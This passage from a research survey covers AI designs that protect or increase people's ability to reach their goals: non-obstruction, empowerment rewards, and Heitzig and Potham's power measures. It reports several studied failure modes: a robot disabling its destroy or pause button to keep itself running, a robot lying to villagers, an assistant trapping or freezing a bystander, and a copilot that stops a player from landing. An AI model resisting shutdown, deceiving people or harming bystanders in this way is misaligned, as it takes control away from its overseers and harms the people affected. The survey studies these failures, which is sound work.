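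Figures from AI companies' own work fit Wei's argument less clearly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the success rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Testing code is usually easier than testing whether an explanation is clear, so on Wei's argument we might have expected the opposite order. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, and an acceptable summary may be easier to write than acceptable infrastructure. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports a search through records of AIs attempting METR's tasks for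 simple, measurable properties that would explain why AIs do so much better at some tasks than at others. It found little or no support for any of the explanations tested, which its author attributes mostly to the method and the data.

A gap in how well an AI serves different goals may also be narrowing when it looks permanent. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an AI safety experiment, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Judged as right or wrong, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that an automatic checker could barely have told them apart, so the task would have looked impossible to train on. The experiment covers only one task, and a task with 14 clear requirements is not very hard to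 check. Still, it is a reason to score partial progress when comparing goals, because a comparison based only on success and failure could show no improvement on a neglected goal for years while the AI was steadily getting better at it.

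## Can an AI be built to protect or enlarge its users' attainable utility?

A value-neutral AI can still be useless or harmful, so people also need some assurance that an AI won't leave them worse off. AUP limits changes only in what the *AI* can attain, but several researchers have tried to measure and protect users' abilities directly.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a simple test in 2020. Choose a set of goals that people might have. An AI is non-obstructive for that set if people pursuing any goal in it would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

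$$V_g(\text{on})\ge V_g(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set}$$

V_g is the value that people with goal g can expect to achieve over a reasonable period, such as a year. It depends on the plans they would really make, which may not be the best possible.

| Goal | AI off | AI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | −1 |
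| Average | 2 | 3.7 | +1.7 |

This AI makes people more powerful on average, but it obstructs the third goal, because people who pursue that goal get 1 when they could have had 2 without the AI. Non-obstruction is the stricter requirement, since the average can rise while one goal suffers but can't fall if none does. An AI that produced 9, 2 and 2 would meet this requirement, although it is far from value-neutral.

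Now suppose that people with the third goal notice the problem early and switch the AI off, which gets them back to 1.95. With a small tolerance, the AI passes. Turner regards this as the main benefit of corrigibility. Designers don't know exactly what people want, but people who can correct an AI will steer it toward their own goals. Corrigibility isn't sufficient if the AI does its damage before anyone can react. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an AI that nobody can correct obstructs no one if it hides, replaces the energy it used and does nothing else.

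Turner illustrates the idea with a small game. With the AI off, a person can choose doughnuts or dogs. With it on, the AI makes the choice, and pancakes are also an option. The AI obstructs somebody if it always makes the same choice, but nobody if it asks the person and follows the answer. The same reasoning covers manipulation. A shopping assistant that gets people to buy blue shoes, whatever colour they first wanted, obstructs everyone who wanted another colour.

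Comparing "on" with "off" causes problems similar to those with AUP's baselines. If another AI is about to kill everyone, people can achieve almost nothing with the AI being tested switched off, so that AI would pass even if it killed everyone itself. A friendly AI would fail if switching it on happened to set off a war. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI, so someone has to decide which goals to leave out. The test also requires predicting what people would do for each goal, which nobody can do reliably.

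Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI designs, not as a design. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction and a version of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability ensures appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

### Measuring control in bits

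Designers who want an AI to *increase* people's abilities need a quantity that it can calculate. Most experiments have used empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising an AI for its own empowerment, whereas an assistant can earn reward for a person's. The empowerment of a state s is

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(A)}\;I(A;S'\mid s)$$

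Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions.

If a person can choose any of four corridors, each leading to a different room, their empowerment is 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If two of the corridors lead to the same room, it falls to about 1.6 bits. If the person ends up in a random room whatever they do, it is zero. Unreliable tools also reduce empowerment. A two-way switch gives 1 bit if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if it has a one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite of what the person wants.

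Unlike attainable utility, empowerment doesn't refer to goals, so an assistant can use it without guessing what the person is trying to do. But it counts every distinguishable result the same. Choosing between eight colours of wallpaper gives a person 3 bits of empowerment, while choosing whether to have a life-saving operation gives 1. For someone whose goal is to survive, access to the operation greatly increases attainable utility, while the choice of wallpaper doesn't affect it.

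### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with a reward of the form

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal E_{\text{human}}$$

where R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on the person's empowerment. Their introductory example is a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go, so it opens one door to each of the two places the person could reach.

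Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. They compared this assistant with others that try to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
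|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

Inferring the person's goal was faster when the assistant had a short, correct list of candidates. Without one, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more clues, and both stayed stuck until time ran out. Raising the person's empowerment avoided this but made the journey slower.

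Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the copilot simulated ten random flights and used the variance of their final positions instead. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with a copilot that had no empowerment reward. The copilot with the reward had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players agreed that it made parts of the game easier, but after a correction for the number of questions asked, they didn't rate their own control significantly higher.

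Variance is a crude substitute. A person whom the wind blows all over a field has a high variance of final positions and no control over any of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a better estimate for larger environments. They measure *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's current action and later states when the person behaves as they normally do. The assistant's reward is an estimate of

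$$\log\frac{P(\text{later state}\mid\text{person's action})}{P(\text{later state})}$$

Suppose a person has a 20% chance of ending up in the garden, and turning left raises it to 80%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 4, or 2 bits. Neural networks learn these ratios from experience, so the assistant doesn't need to simulate the future.

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where its partner was a network trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

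| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant did best in all three, though no real people took part. In Cramped Room, both older methods did worse than acting at random, so an assistant with a bad estimate of what helps can be worse than one with no aim.

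They also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. But a guaranteed average doesn't rule out that one of the goals is obstructed, as happened in the example with three goals.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

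Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

The method, called Empower, starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following word or symbol is. It then keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that continuation and then stop. If the next four items have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three items and leave the fourth to the programmer.

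Nobody has to rate the assistant's suggestions or say what the program is for. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the programs used for training as attempts at 4,138 competition problems.

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 new problems, with Gemma simulating the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower solved more than twice as many problems at the first attempt as the strongest alternative. They then gave 18 people a programming problem and two assistants to try for 15 minutes each, without saying which was which. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the original Llama model, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion.

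| Result | Empower | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is the best evidence so far that real users like an assistant built on this idea. According to a summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the machine-learning conference ICML, the result suggests that people prefer assistants that do the easy work and leave them the interesting parts. The result could also reflect a preference for fewer and shorter interruptions, because the two assistants differed in both respects.

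The method measures empowerment only loosely. It relies on the fact that a predictable action can't carry much information about the future, so a person loses little control by letting the assistant take it. But an unpredictable action may also carry little information about the future. For example, a programmer's name for a variable may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. All the tests used competition problems, so we don't know how well the method works on ordinary software, where a predictable line may still be a mistake.

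### When people want fewer options

Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the Lunar Lander copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Hovering keeps empowerment high because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one on the ground.

Many human goals involve committing to a decision at some point and accepting its consequences. In a forum comment, Zhao gives the examples of tourists who go on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who ask someone to tie them to a tree. Myers and colleagues make the same point about parents, who have fewer choices of holiday once they have a child. An assistant that maximised people's empowerment might therefore try to stop them from having children.

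Measuring the ability to reach goals partly solves this problem. If landing is one of the goals, a copilot that never lets the player land reduces the player's attainable utility for that goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025) take this approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have, without trying to learn which one the person has. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but it would eventually obey, because an order that the robot never carries out gives the person no power.

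In one of their examples, asking the person to confirm an order once works better than not asking or asking twice. The person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%. The person's score is 0.89 if the robot acts on the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. A robot whose objective also includes the person's power in later steps would ask more often, since the person keeps the choice while the robot waits. If the objective gives that power too much weight, the robot goes back to hovering.

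### Options that people can't use

The standard formula for empowerment assumes that a person can take full advantage of every option. An assistant could therefore raise it by adding hundreds of buttons that nobody has time to read about. Heitzig and Potham instead estimate how often the person would really succeed. Their measure of individual power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where C_g is the probability that the person reaches goal g, given their likely mistakes and what everyone else does, with a discount for delay. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. If a person can choose between two results and be certain of getting the one they want, they have 1 bit of power. If they can aim at any of four results but succeed only half the time, the squares add up to 1 and they have 0 bits.

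Suppose each option on a menu serves a different goal, and a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power by this measure | Standard empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.3 bits |

The best menu has about six options, and 20 options are hardly better than two. Standard empowerment rises with every addition.

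This repair depends on a good model of the person. If the robot wrongly believed that the person was only 2.7 times as likely to choose the right option as each wrong one, it would offer about two options and withhold four that the person could have used. The robot also needs a suitable list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope that designers could derive one from the general information about human goals already in language models, without collecting data about each individual.

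### Changing the person instead of the world

What a person can achieve depends partly on the person, so an AI can improve its score by changing them. This is especially a problem for effective empowerment. Suppose someone could go through any of four doors but always uses the first. Their action is certain, so their effective empowerment is zero, although standard empowerment would give them 2 bits. An assistant could raise the score by making them less consistent, even if they had good reasons for always using the first door.

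In Heitzig and Potham's measure, people have more power if they make fewer mistakes. This gives the robot a reason to teach them useful skills and provide clear information. It could equally give the robot a reason to discourage moods or attachments that make people less efficient, since the measure does not distinguish between these kinds of influence.

The robot may also have a reason to deceive people. Suppose nobody in a village will help to repair a bridge unless they expect the others to join in. A robot could tell each villager that the rest have already agreed. If they believe it, the village gets its bridge and everyone can reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might create such false beliefs. They suggest a penalty for any difference between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts, but they haven't tested it. Non-obstruction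 wouldn't rule out the lie either, unless the set of goals included not being deceived.

### Helping one person by trapping another

Most of these experiments involved one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, contains small grids in which a user and a bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. The two aren't competing and can stand on the same goal square. The assistant knows neither person's goal and earns reward only for the user's empowerment.

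In the first grid, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box along a hallway, which shuts the bystander in. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have done equally well if the assistant had stepped aside. In another grid, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more and more as training went on, although it had been given no incentive to harm the bystander. The two people can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander is presumably less likely to get in the user's way.

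Yang and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the user's influence or choice, including the variance measure from AvE, and the bystander lost power with each of them in all four example grids. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but did about as much harm to the bystander.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the first grid by moving the goals and the key that people had to collect. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box into place. These figures are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere, because the researchers designed the grid around a narrow passage and started the user in a trapped position. But the problem could also arise in homes and hospitals, which have many narrow passages and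 where people share equipment and staff.

One possible fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem cases and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the assistant is for. A nurse's robot shouldn't lock patients in their rooms, but the nurse may stop using it if it spends most of its time helping everyone else. The fix also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

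### Protecting the person with the least power

An assistant that maximizes the sum of people's empowerment can still sacrifice one person for another. If two people have eight options each, their total is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. If one has 128 options and the other has one, the total is 7 + 0 = 7 bits, so the assistant would choose the second arrangement.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have less:

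$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

I_h is the power of person h, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with k reliable options adds 1/k to the sum, which the robot tries to keep small. Two people with eight options each give a sum of 1/4. If one person has 128 options and the other has only one, the sum is just over 1, which is much worse.

The formula is meant to protect a person's last remaining choice. Taking someone from two options to one raises the sum by 1/2. Giving more options to another person who starts with two lowers it by less than 1/2, however many they gain, so the robot won't take away one person's last choice to benefit one other person. But it will do so to raise two other people from two options to five, because that lowers the sum by 0.6. To protect one person's last choice against the interests of 1,000 such people, ξ must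 be about 10. At that level, the robot gives almost no weight to anyone except whoever has the least power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this formula from a list of requirements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, and adding a person with unlimited power shouldn't change it. The robot applies similar rules across time and chance, so that it avoids giving people a lot of power now if that would leave them with very little later. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring action, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

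The proofs show that the formula follows from the requirements, but they don't show that a robot could use it safely in the real world. The 2025 version included one experiment, in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person, so the experiment didn't test the protection against inequality. The 2026 version has no experiments and leaves larger tests to later work.

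### Dangerous abilities

A weapon gives its owner more options, so a robot that simply counted options would tend to hand one over. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh this extra power against the power people might lose later. Suppose a person has eight reliable options, and a dangerous tool would add a ninth but might leave them permanently with only one. If the robot just maximised the expected number of options, it would provide the tool if the chance of that loss was below 12.5%. With the formula above and ξ = 1, it would do so only if the chance was below about 1.6%.

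They expect the robot to be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others, but they don't support this prediction with formal analysis. The robot would also have to consider the combined risk from everyone it serves. If it gives a million people an ability, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A robot that assessed each request separately would estimate almost no risk from any of them.

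Non-obstruction avoids this problem because it doesn't reward an AI for adding abilities. An AI that refuses to explain how to make a weapon leaves people no worse off than they would be without the AI. Turner also allows for an AI that deliberately obstructs only some goals, such as torture.

### A helpful robot's off-switch

A robot that greatly increases people's power has a reason to protect itself, since people would lose that power if they destroyed the robot. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases, it would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. It might disable the pause button too if it considers itself very useful or expects people to pause it often.

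A simplified calculation shows why this gets worse as the robot becomes more useful. Suppose a person has two options without the robot and 16 with it. A working destroy button would double the 16, because the person could also decide whether the robot survives. With ξ = 1, the robot leaves the button working only if the chance of the person losing the robot for good is below about 7%. If the robot gives the person 256 options instead of 16, the limit falls to about 0.4%.

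The robot would decide this using its own estimate of how useful it is. If that estimate is too high, the robot could disable the button when people have good reason to press it. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, and they call for independent researchers to look for such failures. The measure also leaves out the robot's own power. A robot that does research and shares its findings could gain far more from them than people do, because people can't understand most of them.

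They mention two changes that might help. One is to give the robot a different task and use the measure only as a limit, so that human power may not fall below its starting level. This resembles non-obstruction, except that it protects a combined total rather than each goal, and it may be that no available action satisfies the limit. The other is to make the robot plan as if it might at any time start acting at random or even working against people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure people can manage without it. People who can manage without the robot also lose less by destroying it, so this change could weaken its reason to disable the button.
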